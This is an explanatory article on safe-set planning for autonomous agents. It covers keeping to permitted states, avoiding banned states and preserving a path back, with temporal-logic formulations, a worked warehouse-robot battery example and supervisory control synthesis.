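# Safe-set planning for autonomous agents: staying within permitted states, avoiding banned states, and recovering from faults

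## What the specification asks of the agent

Safe-set planning is the design of autonomous agents whose goals cover how they reach a result as well as the result itself. A delivery robot should reach its destination, but it should also stay in its own lanes, never run into anyone, and keep enough charge to get home. The "safe set" contains every state from which the agent can avoid all banned states forever. Researchers in AI planning, control engineering, fault-tolerant computing and software verification have all worked on this problem, mostly using different terms.

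*Coverage Path Planning* (2026), a survey of methods for robots that must sweep a whole area, describes battery-powered robots that must keep enough energy after each move to return safely to the charging station. If the remaining charge is not enough to cover the next cell and then return, the robot turns back at once. Stating this rule so that a planner can follow it and a program can check it requires a few definitions.

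### Why reaching a goal state is not enough

Classical planning treats a goal as a set of desirable final states, and any sequence of actions that ends in one of them counts as a correct plan. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined two agents whose plans are correct in this sense. One, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. The other fills a pothole and leaves its steam roller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

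Those failures can happen when only the agent acts, but a changing world adds another difficulty. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, argued that most agents need goals that restrict the whole trajectory by specifying states to avoid and conditions to maintain. Baral, Eiter and colleagues explained this need in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. The environment may change a desired state after the agent reaches it, so reaching that state does not finish the agent's task.

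Baral and colleagues thought it too strong to require that the desired condition hold at all times, because maintaining something implies that it sometimes fails and has to be restored. For many agents, they also rejected the weaker requirement that the condition become true again whenever it fails. Suppose a customer service agent must keep an inbox empty. It answers every message as fast as it can, but new ones arrive faster, so the inbox is never empty again. The agent fails the weaker requirement, just as it would if it never opened a message.

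The problem with this requirement is that it depends only on the sequence of states, not on who caused each change. The proposed alternative, k-maintainability, requires the agent to restore its goal within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere for k steps. Any such proposal needs a model that distinguishes the agent's actions from everyone else's.

### States, actions and policies

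The usual model is a transition system. Baral and colleagues write it as a quadruple (S, A, Φ, poss):

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions, some belonging to the agent and the rest to the environment.
- Φ(s, a) is the set of states that can result when action a happens in state s. If it has more than one member, the outcome is uncertain.
- poss(s) is the set of actions that can happen in state s.

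A trajectory is an infinite alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, in which each action is possible in the state before it and each new state is one of that action's possible results. The agent and the environment don't have to take turns, so five environment actions may follow a single agent action. This makes the model less forgiving than a board game and closer to conditions in a warehouse.

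A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each state or, if the agent needs memory, for each history. Choosing a policy removes the agent's other options but leaves every environment action possible. A state is reachable if some trajectory leads to it from the starting state.

Control engineers similarly distinguish controllable events, which the agent or its supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable events, which they cannot. A supervisor is a component that blocks some controllable events and leaves the rest to the agent. Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, compared ten formal definitions of controllability. The common intuition is that a supervisor is realizable only if it never disables an uncontrollable event that the machine could produce.

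The agent must also avoid any state from which a disturbance it cannot prevent could move it into a banned state. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a robot that travels between numbered locations, from 0 to a goal at 7, where location 6 is dangerous. At location 4, a disturbance can push the robot into 6, and no supervisor can stop it. The supervisor therefore blocks the move from 1 to 4, even though location 4 is harmless in itself and one step from the goal.

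### Permitted, tolerated and banned states

The simplest specifications sort states into two classes. Sogokon and Suri, in *Autonomous Systems*, describe a safety specification as a list of possible initial states plus a list of unsafe states that the system must never enter. This leaves nothing to say about an agent that a fault has pushed somewhere undesirable but not disastrous. (A fault here is a change of state that the agent did not choose and that normal operation does not include.)

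Work on fault-tolerant programs allows for states that are neither legitimate nor banned. *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions* (2015) uses an invariant, the set of the program's legitimate states, and a fault-span, the set of states the program can reach when faults occur. A separate safety specification rules out certain transitions, even during recovery. A "failsafe" program satisfies the safety specification when faults occur, and a "masking" program also recovers to its invariant.

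The specification divides the agent's states into three classes. The agent may operate in permitted states. It must never enter banned states, even after a fault, and a specification can ban events in the same way. All other states are tolerated, which means the agent may enter them but must be able to leave. The specification also defines a return set, the states to which the agent must always have a path. This set can contain all the permitted states or just a few of them, such as being at a charging dock.

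With these classes in hand, the specification makes three demands.

- Stay: in normal operation, the agent keeps to permitted states.
- Avoid: no banned state or banned event ever occurs, whatever faults have come before.
- Keep a way back: from every reachable state, some path leads to the return set.

Weld and Etzioni proposed a rough version of this specification in 1994. Their "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any step, and it overrides the user's orders. Their "restore" constraint lets the agent disturb a condition if it restores that condition by the end of the plan, but the user's orders override this constraint. Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent causes change and that plans end. An agent that runs indefinitely has no final step at which to check that the condition has been restored, so it must have a way to restore the condition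 at every step.

The agent must meet every demand, even if doing so takes more time or energy. Some tools, however, represent a demand as a large penalty. In *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024), a robot's battery must never be empty, but the software that generated the strategies could not accept such a constraint directly. The designers instead attached a penalty of 10,000,000 to each violation, so large that no energy saving could make up for it.

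### A warehouse robot with a battery

For example, suppose a robot works in a corridor with positions x = 0 to 4 and a charging dock at position 0. Its battery level b runs from 0 to 8. In the corridor, its state is the pair (x, b), so (3, 5) means position 3 with five units of charge left. A side room next to position 3 has power but no exit. The room counts as a single state because the battery level no longer matters inside.

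| Action | Where it is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | (0, b) | (0, 8) |
| Leave the dock | (0, b) with b ≥ 1 | (1, b − 1) |
| Move towards the dock | (x, b) with x ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | (x − 1, b − 1) |
| Move away from the dock | (x, b) with x from 1 to 3 and b ≥ 1 | (x + 1, b − 1) |
| Wait in the corridor | (x, b) with x ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | (x, b − 1) |
| Enter the side room | (3, b) with b ≥ 1 | Side room |
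| Wait in the side room | Side room | Side room |

Five positions and nine battery levels give 45 states, and the side room brings the total to 46. The four states (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0) are banned because the robot is in the corridor with a flat battery and cannot act. The state (0, 0) is harmless because the robot is at the charger. The side room is tolerated, and the other 41 states are permitted. The return set is the dock at any battery level. In this basic version, the robot controls every action.

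Suppose the robot has to fetch something from position 4. If it leaves the dock with four units, it passes through (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) and arrives at (4, 0). A classical planner with the goal "x = 4" would accept that plan, even though it ends in a banned state. With a full battery, the robot arrives at (4, 4), with just enough charge for the four moves back to (0, 0).

Suppose the robot leaves with a full battery, drives to (3, 5) and enters the side room. It has power there, so its battery will never run flat in the corridor. No later step can take it to a banned state, so "avoid" is satisfied for all time. But the room has no exit, so the robot cannot return to the dock, and "keep a way back" fails. If the robot entered by choice, it also violated "stay". If a fault rolled it through the door, "keep a way back" is the only one of the three demands violated.

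At (3, 2) the robot needs three moves to reach the dock and has charge for two. It can run out of charge in the corridor or enter the side room, and a planner given only the "avoid" requirement will send it into the room. The robot was already unable to reach the dock from (3, 2), a permitted state in which nothing was visibly wrong.

### Safety, liveness and the way back

The demands also differ in the evidence needed to show that an agent has broken them. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. They treated a run that halts as one that repeats its last state forever. A system has the property if all its runs are in the set.

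A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P, so every violation happens at an identifiable moment. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P, so no finite run can violate it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

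"Avoid" is a safety property. If the robot leaves the dock with a full battery and then waits at position 1, the seventh wait takes it to (1, 0), and those eight steps are enough to prove a violation. "Stay" is also a safety property, provided the record shows which changes were faults. "The robot visits the dock again and again" is a liveness property, which no finite log of the robot's movements can refute. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) points out that a finite run can permanently confirm some properties. "The robot returns to the dock at least once" is an example.

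A requirement to reach a state becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. In the robot-collective case study, all robots must be back at their initial locations at time T so that the plan can repeat. This is a safety property because a log that stops at T is enough to detect a violation.

The requirement "keep a way back" fits neither definition, because it concerns what the agent could still do, and a single run shows only what the agent did. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) studies such requirements under the name "always possibly P", which means that after any finite part of any run, the system can still continue in a way that makes P true. *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) extends the classification to trees of possible futures, where "for all paths" and "there is a path" are separate notions.

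The side room shows why the liveness property alone cannot replace the path-back property. Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any continuation, including one in which the robot passes through a wall, so a robot shut in the room has not yet violated "visits the dock again and again". But it will certainly violate the property, because none of its possible sequences of transitions leads back to the dock. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an arithmetical example. A number x starts at 1, each step that changes it multiplies it by an integer from 2 to 7, and x must be odd infinitely often. Multiplying by an even number is allowed, but x then stays even forever. Lamport calls a pair of safety and liveness properties "machine closed" if every finite run that satisfies the safety property extends to a run that satisfies both. The path-back property amounts to machine closure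 between the system's transitions and the requirement to visit the return set infinitely often.

Lamport doubted that possibility makes a good requirement. In a comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he wrote that nobody cares whether a system might produce the right answer, only that it never produces a wrong one and eventually produces some answer. He saw possibility properties as a way to check that a mathematical model was sensible. His objection is much weaker for an agent that chooses its own actions, because a path the agent can follow is an option it can use in an emergency.

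A path back may depend on events the agent does not control. Supervisory control has a similar property to the path-back property, called nonblocking, which means that every reachable state can still lead to a marked state, such as a finished task. The supervised robot of Liu and colleagues is nonblocking. Yet once it reaches location 1, the supervisor disables both of the robot's own moves, so it can continue toward the goal only if a disturbance happens to carry it to location 5. The warehouse robot avoids this problem as long as it controls every move, but the problem will return with the first outside event added to the model.

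## Writing the three demands in temporal logic

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a system changes over time. A planner can take such a statement as its goal, and a program can check whether a model of the system satisfies it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, while computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching futures possible from each state. Both can express "avoid" and "stay", but only CTL can express "keep a way back".

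### Statements about one run

LTL starts from labels that are true or false in each state. Useful labels for the warehouse robot are permitted, banned, dock (the robot is at position 0) and room (it is in the side room). Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), the logic has operators that refer to later points in the run:

- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds now or at some later point.
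- G p: p holds now and at every later point.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every point before that.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from its starting state does. Operators can be combined. For example, GF dock means that the robot visits the dock infinitely often.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a longer formula for a mobile robot. The robot must keep returning to the kitchen, go to the meeting room straight after each kitchen visit, recharge regularly, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. The printed formula ends in ¬G epoxy, which only rules out spending the whole run on the epoxy. Keeping the robot off it altogether requires the reverse order, G ¬epoxy.

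"Avoid" has the same form, G ¬banned. "Stay" would simply be G permitted if nothing ever went wrong, but the formula has to excuse steps that the robot did not choose. Suppose the label fault is true in any state that the robot has just entered through a fault. "Stay" then becomes

permitted ∧ G((permitted ∧ X ¬fault) → X permitted).

The formula means that the robot starts in a permitted state, and every step from a permitted state leads to another permitted state unless the step is a fault. So it holds if a fault rolls the robot into the side room, but fails if the robot drives in.

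### Turning a banned event into a banned state

These formulas refer to states, but a specification can also ban events. Suppose the robot must never wait at position 2, where it would block a fire door. Waiting at (2, 6) leads to (2, 5), but so does an ordinary move from (1, 6). Banning (2, 5) would therefore forbid harmless trips.

The designer fixes this by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 0, changes to 1 when the robot waits at position 2, and never changes back. The state (2, 5) splits into (2, 5, 0) and (2, 5, 1), and the designer bans every state whose flag is 1. The model grows from 46 states to at most 92.

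Some bans concern a sequence of events, such as "never wait in the corridor twice in a row". The designer handles these by adding a monitor, a small automaton that changes state with each action. This one needs three states: "clear", "one wait" and "violated". A wait in the corridor takes it from "clear" to "one wait", and a second wait takes it to "violated", where it remains. Any other action takes it from "one wait" back to "clear". The robot and the monitor together have at most 46 × 3 = 138 states, and the designer bans those in which the monitor is in "violated". The method works for every safety property whose violations a finite automaton can recognise.

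The fault label is also a flag, but it lasts for only one state. Dixon and McCabe-Dansted use the same device in *Resolution for a Temporal Logic of Robustness* to translate a logic with faulty steps into CTL, which has only one kind of step. Their label "viol" marks each state the system enters through a failure. If the flag were permanent and the return set included only states with the flag at 0, no path would lead back to that set after a fault.

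### Statements about branching futures

CTL puts a quantifier over runs in front of each temporal operator. A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here", so a CTL formula is true or false of a state:

- AG p: p holds in every state reachable from here.
- AF p: every run from here reaches a state where p holds.
- EF p: some run from here reaches a state where p holds.
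- AX p and EX p: p holds in every next state, or in some next state.

"Avoid" becomes AG ¬banned, where AG means that the condition holds in every reachable state. "Keep a way back" becomes AG EF return, where return labels the states in the return set and EF requires a path to one of them. In the university lecture *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) uses "it is possible to recover from any fault" as a standard example of a branching-time property.

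For the warehouse robot, the formula is AG EF dock. It is false in the full 46-state model because the robot can enter the side room. It becomes true if the robot starts at the dock and a supervisor blocks both the side room and every action that would leave too little charge to return to the dock.

A fixed policy is an extreme restriction. If it chooses exactly one action in each state, and neither chance nor the environment affects what happens next, each state has only one future. "Some path leads to the dock" then means that the robot will go there. To learn what the robot could do in an emergency, designers have to check the formula on a model that still contains the robot's other options.

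### Why LTL cannot express the way back

A short proof in lecture notes by the computer scientist Mike Gordon uses two tiny models. In warehouse terms, both start with the robot in a side room.

- Model M has two states, s₀ (in the room) and s₁ (at the dock). Its transitions are s₀ → s₀, s₀ → s₁ and s₁ → s₁. The label dock is true only in s₁.
- Model M′ has only the state s₀ and the transition s₀ → s₀, so the room has no exit.

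The proof takes four steps.

1. M′ has exactly one run, s₀, s₀, s₀, …. This is also a run of M, the one in which the robot never leaves although it could.
2. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. Any LTL formula that is true of M is therefore true of M′ as well.
3. "The robot can always reach the dock" is true of M, since the robot needs one step from s₀ and none from s₁. It is false of M′.
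4. Suppose some LTL formula φ expressed this property. By step 3, φ would be true of M. By step 2, it would then be true of M′, where the property is false. So no such φ exists.

*“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses the same pair of models to prove that no linear-time formula is equivalent to EF p.

Removing runs from a system never makes a true LTL formula false, but removing even one transition can make an AG EF formula false by eliminating the only way back. Engineers usually remove runs when they refine an abstract design into a detailed one. Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, notes in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026) that refinement does not preserve possibility properties, so engineers who checked AG EF on an early model have to check it again on the finished controller.

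LTL also cannot distinguish two systems that have the same runs but branch at different moments. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) gives an example of two vending machines from a textbook by Baier and Katoen. After payment, one machine still allows either soda or beer, while the other has already blocked one of its two buttons. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so every LTL formula has the same truth value for both.

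CTL also cannot express some useful requirements. One is FG permitted, which means that the system eventually stays in permitted states forever, as a robot does when it settles down after a disturbance. Tripakis gives the theorem that no CTL formula is equivalent to it. The obvious candidate, AF AG permitted, is too strong. Suppose a robot can either idle in a permitted state forever or pass once through a tolerated state into another permitted state that it never leaves. Every run eventually stays in permitted states, so FG permitted holds. But a robot that idles forever could still move to the tolerated state at any time. AG permitted is therefore never true on that run, so AF AG permitted fails.

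Emerson and Halpern defined a larger logic, CTL*, which covers both cases by allowing any LTL formula after A or E. They were answering Lamport, who had concluded in 1980 that linear time was the better basis for reasoning about concurrent programs. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying existing programs, but argued that a complete specification of a program that makes choices must also require the alternatives to exist.

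Lamport later found a way to prove "always possibly p" for a particular system in linear-time logic. The prover picks a subset of the system's steps and shows that taking only those steps from some point on leads to p, and that any finite run can switch to them. In Lamport's example, a system repeatedly changes x by 1 in either direction, and it can change y by 1 only while x is 0. To prove that y can always reach 17, the prover picks the steps that bring x towards 0 and then bring y towards 17. For the supervised warehouse robot, the prover picks the steps that move it towards the dock, so the proof contains a recovery policy.

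Another way around the limitation is to compute the states from which a particular robot can get home, then require the robot to stay among them, which is an ordinary safety property. In the warehouse, this property is G(¬room ∧ b ≥ x). It includes b ≥ x because the robot needs one unit of charge for each position between it and the dock.

### How strong the recovery demand should be

AG EF return requires only that a path exists, and designers often want a stronger guarantee. Suppose a fault has rolled the robot into the side room, which now has a door to (3, 8) because the robot can charge inside. The formulas in this table apply only to the room. Dropping "room →" extends them to every reachable state.

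| Demand | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return is possible | AG(room → EF dock) | Only a worker outside can open the door. The robot cannot force its return. |
| The robot can force its return | AG(room → ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F dock) | The robot can open the door with a button, but it may also wait inside forever. |
| Return happens on every run | AG(room → AF dock) | The robot's policy is to press the button at once and drive home, which takes four steps. A limit of three steps would fail. |
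| Return happens within k steps | AG(room → AF≤k dock) | The same policy succeeds with k = 4. |

Each demand implies the ones above it. The notation ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL for systems that interact with an environment. ATL treats the future as a game in which the robot makes its own choices and an opponent makes all the others. The formula is true if the robot has a strategy that reaches the dock whatever the opponent does. E and A are the extreme cases. With E, every player cooperates to reach the dock, and with A, the opponent makes every choice, including the robot's.

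Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for sharing memory between processors. Its CTL specification required that a processor could always eventually read and write. That formula is true even if access depends on help from the other processors, which the paper calls "collaborative possibility". The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do, which the paper calls "adversarial possibility". This stronger requirement is not much harder to check, because checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game, provided the model has no fairness assumptions.

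A strategy is useless if a hostile environment keeps acting and the robot never gets a turn. The designer must either assume that the robot gets a turn often enough or fall back on k-maintainability.

Planning researchers drew a similar distinction when studying actions with uncertain results. *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic Actions* (Baral and Zhao, 2004) points out that "achieve p" can mean making sure of p, trying one's best, or preferring a guaranteed success to a possible one. *Goal Specification, Non-Determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (Baral and Zhao, 2006) shows that LTL and even CTL* cannot express many such goals. The paper's language, P-CTL*, adds the quantifiers "there is a policy" and "for all policies", because a path that might happen differs from a policy the agent can adopt.

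In a finite model without fairness assumptions, if every run reaches the dock, then every run reaches it in fewer steps than the model has states. A run that avoided the dock for as many steps as there are states would have to repeat a state, and the system could then go round that loop forever. Requiring every run to reach the dock within k steps therefore only makes an existing limit specific. The requirement adds a new kind of guarantee only if the model relies on an assumption such as "the worker opens the door eventually".

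In CTL a step limit is shorthand. For example, AF≤2 dock stands for dock ∨ AX(dock ∨ AX dock). Limits in seconds need a different logic, such as signal temporal logic (STL), which Tumova and colleagues describe. STL works on continuous signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. In STL, G(fault → F[0,60] dock) requires the robot to reach the dock within 60 seconds of any fault.

STL can also measure how close a run came to breaking the rule. For a formula of the form G(margin ≥ 0), the score is the smallest margin over the whole run. Here the margin is b − x, the charge left minus the distance to the dock. If the robot drives from the dock to position 4 and back on a full battery, the margin falls from 8 to 0 at (4, 4) and stays at 0 on the way back. The run scores 0, so the robot obeys the rule, but wasting one unit of charge beyond position 3 would have stranded it.

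Demands about probability do not fit neatly into this order. Suppose the door button works nine times in ten, independently each time, and the robot keeps pressing until the door opens. In one possible run the button fails every time, so "return happens on every run" is false, even though the robot eventually gets home with probability 1. Five steps allow for two presses and three moves, so the robot gets home within five steps with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Probabilistic CTL, which Tumova and colleagues mention as a language for robots with imprecise sensors or actuators, can express this as Pr≥0.99(F≤5 dock). The figure assumes that presses fail independently. If the button fails because it has jammed, a second press does not help, and the probability is only 0.9.

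When chance makes all the remaining choices in a finite model with fixed probabilities, AG EF dock guarantees that the robot eventually reaches the dock with probability 1. There is some number of steps n and some ε > 0 such that, wherever the robot is, it reaches the dock within n steps with probability at least ε. The probability of missing the dock through m such stretches in a row is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The guarantee no longer holds if an opponent can choose the worst outcome every time.

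### When the formula holds for the wrong reason

F includes the present moment, so EF permitted is true in every permitted state. If an agent never leaves the permitted states, AG EF permitted is already true, so it adds nothing to "stay". At (3, 2), the warehouse robot satisfies EF permitted without moving, even though it can no longer reach the dock.

The formula becomes informative when the return set is smaller, such as the dock, or when the model includes faults that push the agent out of the permitted states. For example, if a fault can roll the robot into the original room with no exit, AG EF permitted becomes false. Designers should therefore check that some run leaves the permitted states before they rely on the result.

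Hillel Wayne's Computer Things describes a similar check for a worker process that must always leave its "Retry" state. A model in which the process never enters that state passes trivially. TLA+ and Alloy, the specification languages Wayne mainly uses, have no built-in operator for possibility, so he asks the tool to verify that "Retry" never happens and hopes for a counterexample. This works for a single "can this happen?" question but not for AG EF, which needs a tool that can check CTL.

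AG EF can also hold when the robot's return depends on an event that it can't control and that may never happen. In the room whose door opens only from outside, the robot has a path to the dock, but the path requires the worker to open the door. The supervised robot of Liu and colleagues likewise passed its nonblocking test by relying on a disturbance to carry it onwards. AG EF holds even for the exitless side room if the model contains a fault that rolls the robot out as well as one that rolls it in. The surest fix is to require a return that the robot can force. At a minimum, the path home should not depend on another fault.

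### Goal languages with recovery built in

The logic RoCTL, which Dixon and McCabe-Dansted studied, can exclude faults from the path home. It divides steps into successes and failures. A and E still range over all runs, but O ("obligatory") means "on every run from here without failures" and P ("permissible") means "on some run from here without failures". The three demands become

- Stay: permitted ∧ AG(permitted → OG permitted)
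- Avoid: AG ¬banned
- Keep a way back: AG PF return

In the last formula, AG covers every state the robot can reach, including through failures, and PF requires that each of those states has a route home with no further failures. That route may still depend on the worker's help, because RoCTL does not separate the agent's choices from other people's.

RoCTL can also express what should happen after a rule has failed. Dixon and McCabe-Dansted give the example of a network link that should stay connected but, if it disconnects, should stay disconnected. Another operator, "robustly", requires a property to hold on the current run and on every run that departs from it with at most one additional failure. Nesting the operator n times allows for up to n additional failures.

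In one example, a cat never eats in two consecutive hours, and its owners might forget to fill the bowl. The bowl must be full at feeding time even if they have forgotten once. The formulas imply that trying to fill it every hour is enough. Reasoning with the "robustly" operator takes a lot of computation, though. The only known decision procedure for the full logic, RoCTL*, relies on another logic whose complexity grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Without "robustly" and its counterpart "prone", RoCTL translates into CTL with only a linear increase in length. The three formulas above use neither operator, so they can be translated this way.

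The older goals of Weld and Etzioni are simpler because they restrict only changes from the world's initial state. For a condition c, "dont-disturb" amounts to c → G c, while "restore" applies only at the end of the plan. Neither requires the agent to repair what was already wrong, so if a file that should be private is readable at the start, the agent need not protect it. Any set of "dont-disturb" constraints is therefore consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

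Weld and Etzioni also showed how a planner can enforce such a goal. Suppose every file must either remain on disk or have a copy on tape. Before adding an action to the plan, the planner works out when the action's effects would break the constraint. Deleting paper.tex breaks it if the file has no copy on tape. The planner then has four options:

- Disavow: accept the action if its effect was already true at the start.
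- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false.
- Evade: make another part of the constraint true, so that the effect does no harm.
- Refuse: reject the action and look for another.

The planner can't use "disavow" because the file exists at the start, and it can't use "confront" because the delete command always deletes. It must copy the file to tape first or find another way to free up space.

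For "restore", the planner first finds a plan that achieves the user's goal and then adds steps to clean up. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that this can fail when two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one whose mess cannot be cleaned up. Reconsidering the first phase to avoid this could lead to an exhaustive search. They had not met the problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they thought, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

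In the warehouse, entering the original side room cannot be undone, because no clean-up step brings the robot out again. If the user's goal is "be somewhere with power", the dock and the side room both achieve it. To choose correctly between them, the planner has to know in advance which states the robot can return from.

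## Computing where the agent can stay safe and still return

A planner can work out in advance which states let the agent stay safe and still return. It starts with every state that is not banned and deletes those from which the agent cannot stay out of banned states indefinitely. It then deletes states with no path to the return set. Each deletion can disqualify other states, so the planner alternates these two steps until nothing changes. The agent may then take any action that keeps it among the remaining states.

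### The safety test

The safety test works on a set X, which at first contains every state that is not banned.

1. Delete a state from X if an uncontrollable event can take the agent from there to a state outside X.
2. Delete a state from X if the agent has no action there whose possible results all lie in X.
3. Repeat both steps until a full pass deletes nothing.

If the model has n states, the test needs at most n + 1 passes, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state.

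When the deletions stop, X is the safe set, the largest set of states from which some policy avoids banned states forever. The proof relies on controlled invariance. A set W is controlled invariant if, in every state of W, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it in W and no uncontrollable event can take it out. The final X has this property, so an agent in X can stay there forever by always choosing such an action.

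The final X is as large as possible. Let W be any controlled invariant set that contains no banned state. At the start, X contains all of W. As long as it does, every state in W passes the test, because an action that keeps the agent in W also keeps it in X, and no uncontrollable event leads out of W. The planner therefore never deletes a state of W. The states reachable under any policy that avoids banned states forever form such a set, so they all remain in X.

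The proof also shows that the order of the deletions does not affect the result. It requires a finite number of states, so machines that move continuously need other methods.

For the warehouse robot, X starts with 42 of the model's 46 states, leaving out the four in which the robot has a flat battery in the corridor. At (2, 1), the robot can move either way or wait, and all three actions lead to a flat battery. At (4, 1), both available actions do the same. The planner deletes these two states. It keeps (1, 1), where the robot can move to the dock, and (3, 1), where it can enter the side room. On the next pass, it keeps (4, 2) because the robot can move to (3, 1) and then into the room. It deletes no other states, so the safe set has 40 states.

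### The path test

The side room and the dock both pass the safety test, since the robot can stay in either forever. To tell them apart, the planner searches backwards from the return set. It first collects the return states in X, then repeatedly adds every state in X from which some event leads to a collected state. When it can add no more, it deletes the rest of X. The whole path to a return state must lie inside X, because a path that leaves X would take the agent somewhere unsafe.

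In the warehouse, the search starts from the nine dock states and works outwards. It collects (1, b) for b ≥ 1, (2, b) for b ≥ 2, and so on. It never reaches the side room or the states (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 3), so the planner deletes all five. The remaining 35 are exactly the states with b ≥ x.

The planner now repeats the safety test on the 35 states. All of them pass. The robot can charge if it is at the dock. Elsewhere it can move towards the dock, which lowers x and b by one each and so keeps b ≥ x. A supervisor can enforce the result with three rules:

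- Leave the dock, or move further away from it, only if b ≥ x + 2.
- Wait in the corridor only if b ≥ x + 1.
- Never enter the side room.

The robot may charge or move towards the dock whenever it likes. At (3, 3), moving towards the dock is the only action left.

### When a worker can push the robot

Suppose a worker can push the robot from position 3 into the side room at any moment, and the supervisor cannot prevent this. The room is not banned, so at first the safety test still leaves 40 states, and the path test again reduces them to 35.

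But the room is now outside the set, and the worker can push the robot there from every state at position 3. When the planner repeats the safety test, it deletes the six remaining states at that position. It then deletes the states at position 4 one at a time. From (4, 4) the robot can move to (3, 3) or wait, which leads to (4, 3), and the planner has already deleted both. From (4, 5) the robot can no longer move to (3, 4), and waiting leads to (4, 4). The planner deletes (4, 6), (4, 7) and (4, 8) for the same reason, which leaves 24 states.

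| Position | Not banned | After the safety test | After the path test | With the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dock) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Side room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 40 | 35 | 24 |

The supervisor now has to stop the robot at position 2, so the robot can never fetch anything from position 4. If the job requires going there, the designer has to change the warehouse, perhaps by locking the side room. If the robot starts at position 3, no supervisor can meet the specification, because the planner has deleted the starting state.

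In this example, the planner needs only the safety test after the first path test, because every action in the corridor uses charge and so the robot cannot loop forever. Other models need the path test again. Suppose position 4 also had a charger, but was not in the return set. The robot could charge there forever, so position 4 would pass the safety test even after the planner had deleted position 3. The planner would need another backward search to detect that the robot could no longer reach the return set.

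### Supervisory control

Control engineers call this kind of computation supervisor synthesis. It belongs to supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in 1987. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains the theory for newcomers. The engineer supplies a "plant", a finite automaton that describes everything the machine could physically do, and specifies which events are uncontrollable and which states are marked, usually because they complete a task. For the warehouse robot, the marked states are the return set.

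Formally, a supervisor is a function from the history of events to the set of events that may happen next. This set must include every uncontrollable event. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule out options but cannot make things happen. If the supervisor leaves several events open, the machine chooses among them.

The running example is a coffee machine that can grind beans, brew coffee and deliver a cup. The supervisor cannot stop a customer from pressing the button, but it can block the other events. It must allow exactly two recipes: one round of grinding followed by two of brewing, or two of grinding followed by three of brewing. After the first round of grinding, the supervisor allows both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe open. After a second round, it blocks grinding because neither recipe uses a third. If grinding were uncontrollable,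 no supervisor could restrict the machine to these recipes, because it could not prevent a third round.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory requires a supervisor to be nonblocking as well as to prevent bad behaviour. If prevention were the only requirement, the engineer could try the supervisor that blocks every controllable event, and if that one failed, all the others would too. But it would usually be useless, because the warehouse robot would never leave the dock to do any work. It might also leave a machine stuck halfway through a task, so the theory needs the nonblocking requirement too.

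Let L be the set of all finite event sequences that the supervised machine can produce, and let Lₘ contain those that end in a marked state. The supervisor is nonblocking if every sequence in L is in Lₘ or can be extended to a sequence in Lₘ. Ehlers and colleagues state as a lemma that this holds exactly when every reachable state of the supervised machine has a path to a marked state. This is the path-back property, AG EF return, except that CTL assumes every run continues forever, while a nonblocking machine may stop permanently in a marked state.

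Staying safe can conflict with completing the task. Ehlers and colleagues describe a machine in which an uncontrollable event happens first, then a controllable one, and then possibly another uncontrollable one. The task is complete after the second event, and the specification bans the third. If the supervisor allows the second event, it cannot prevent the third, but if it blocks the second, the machine never completes its task. So no supervisor can meet both requirements, although one could meet either requirement alone.

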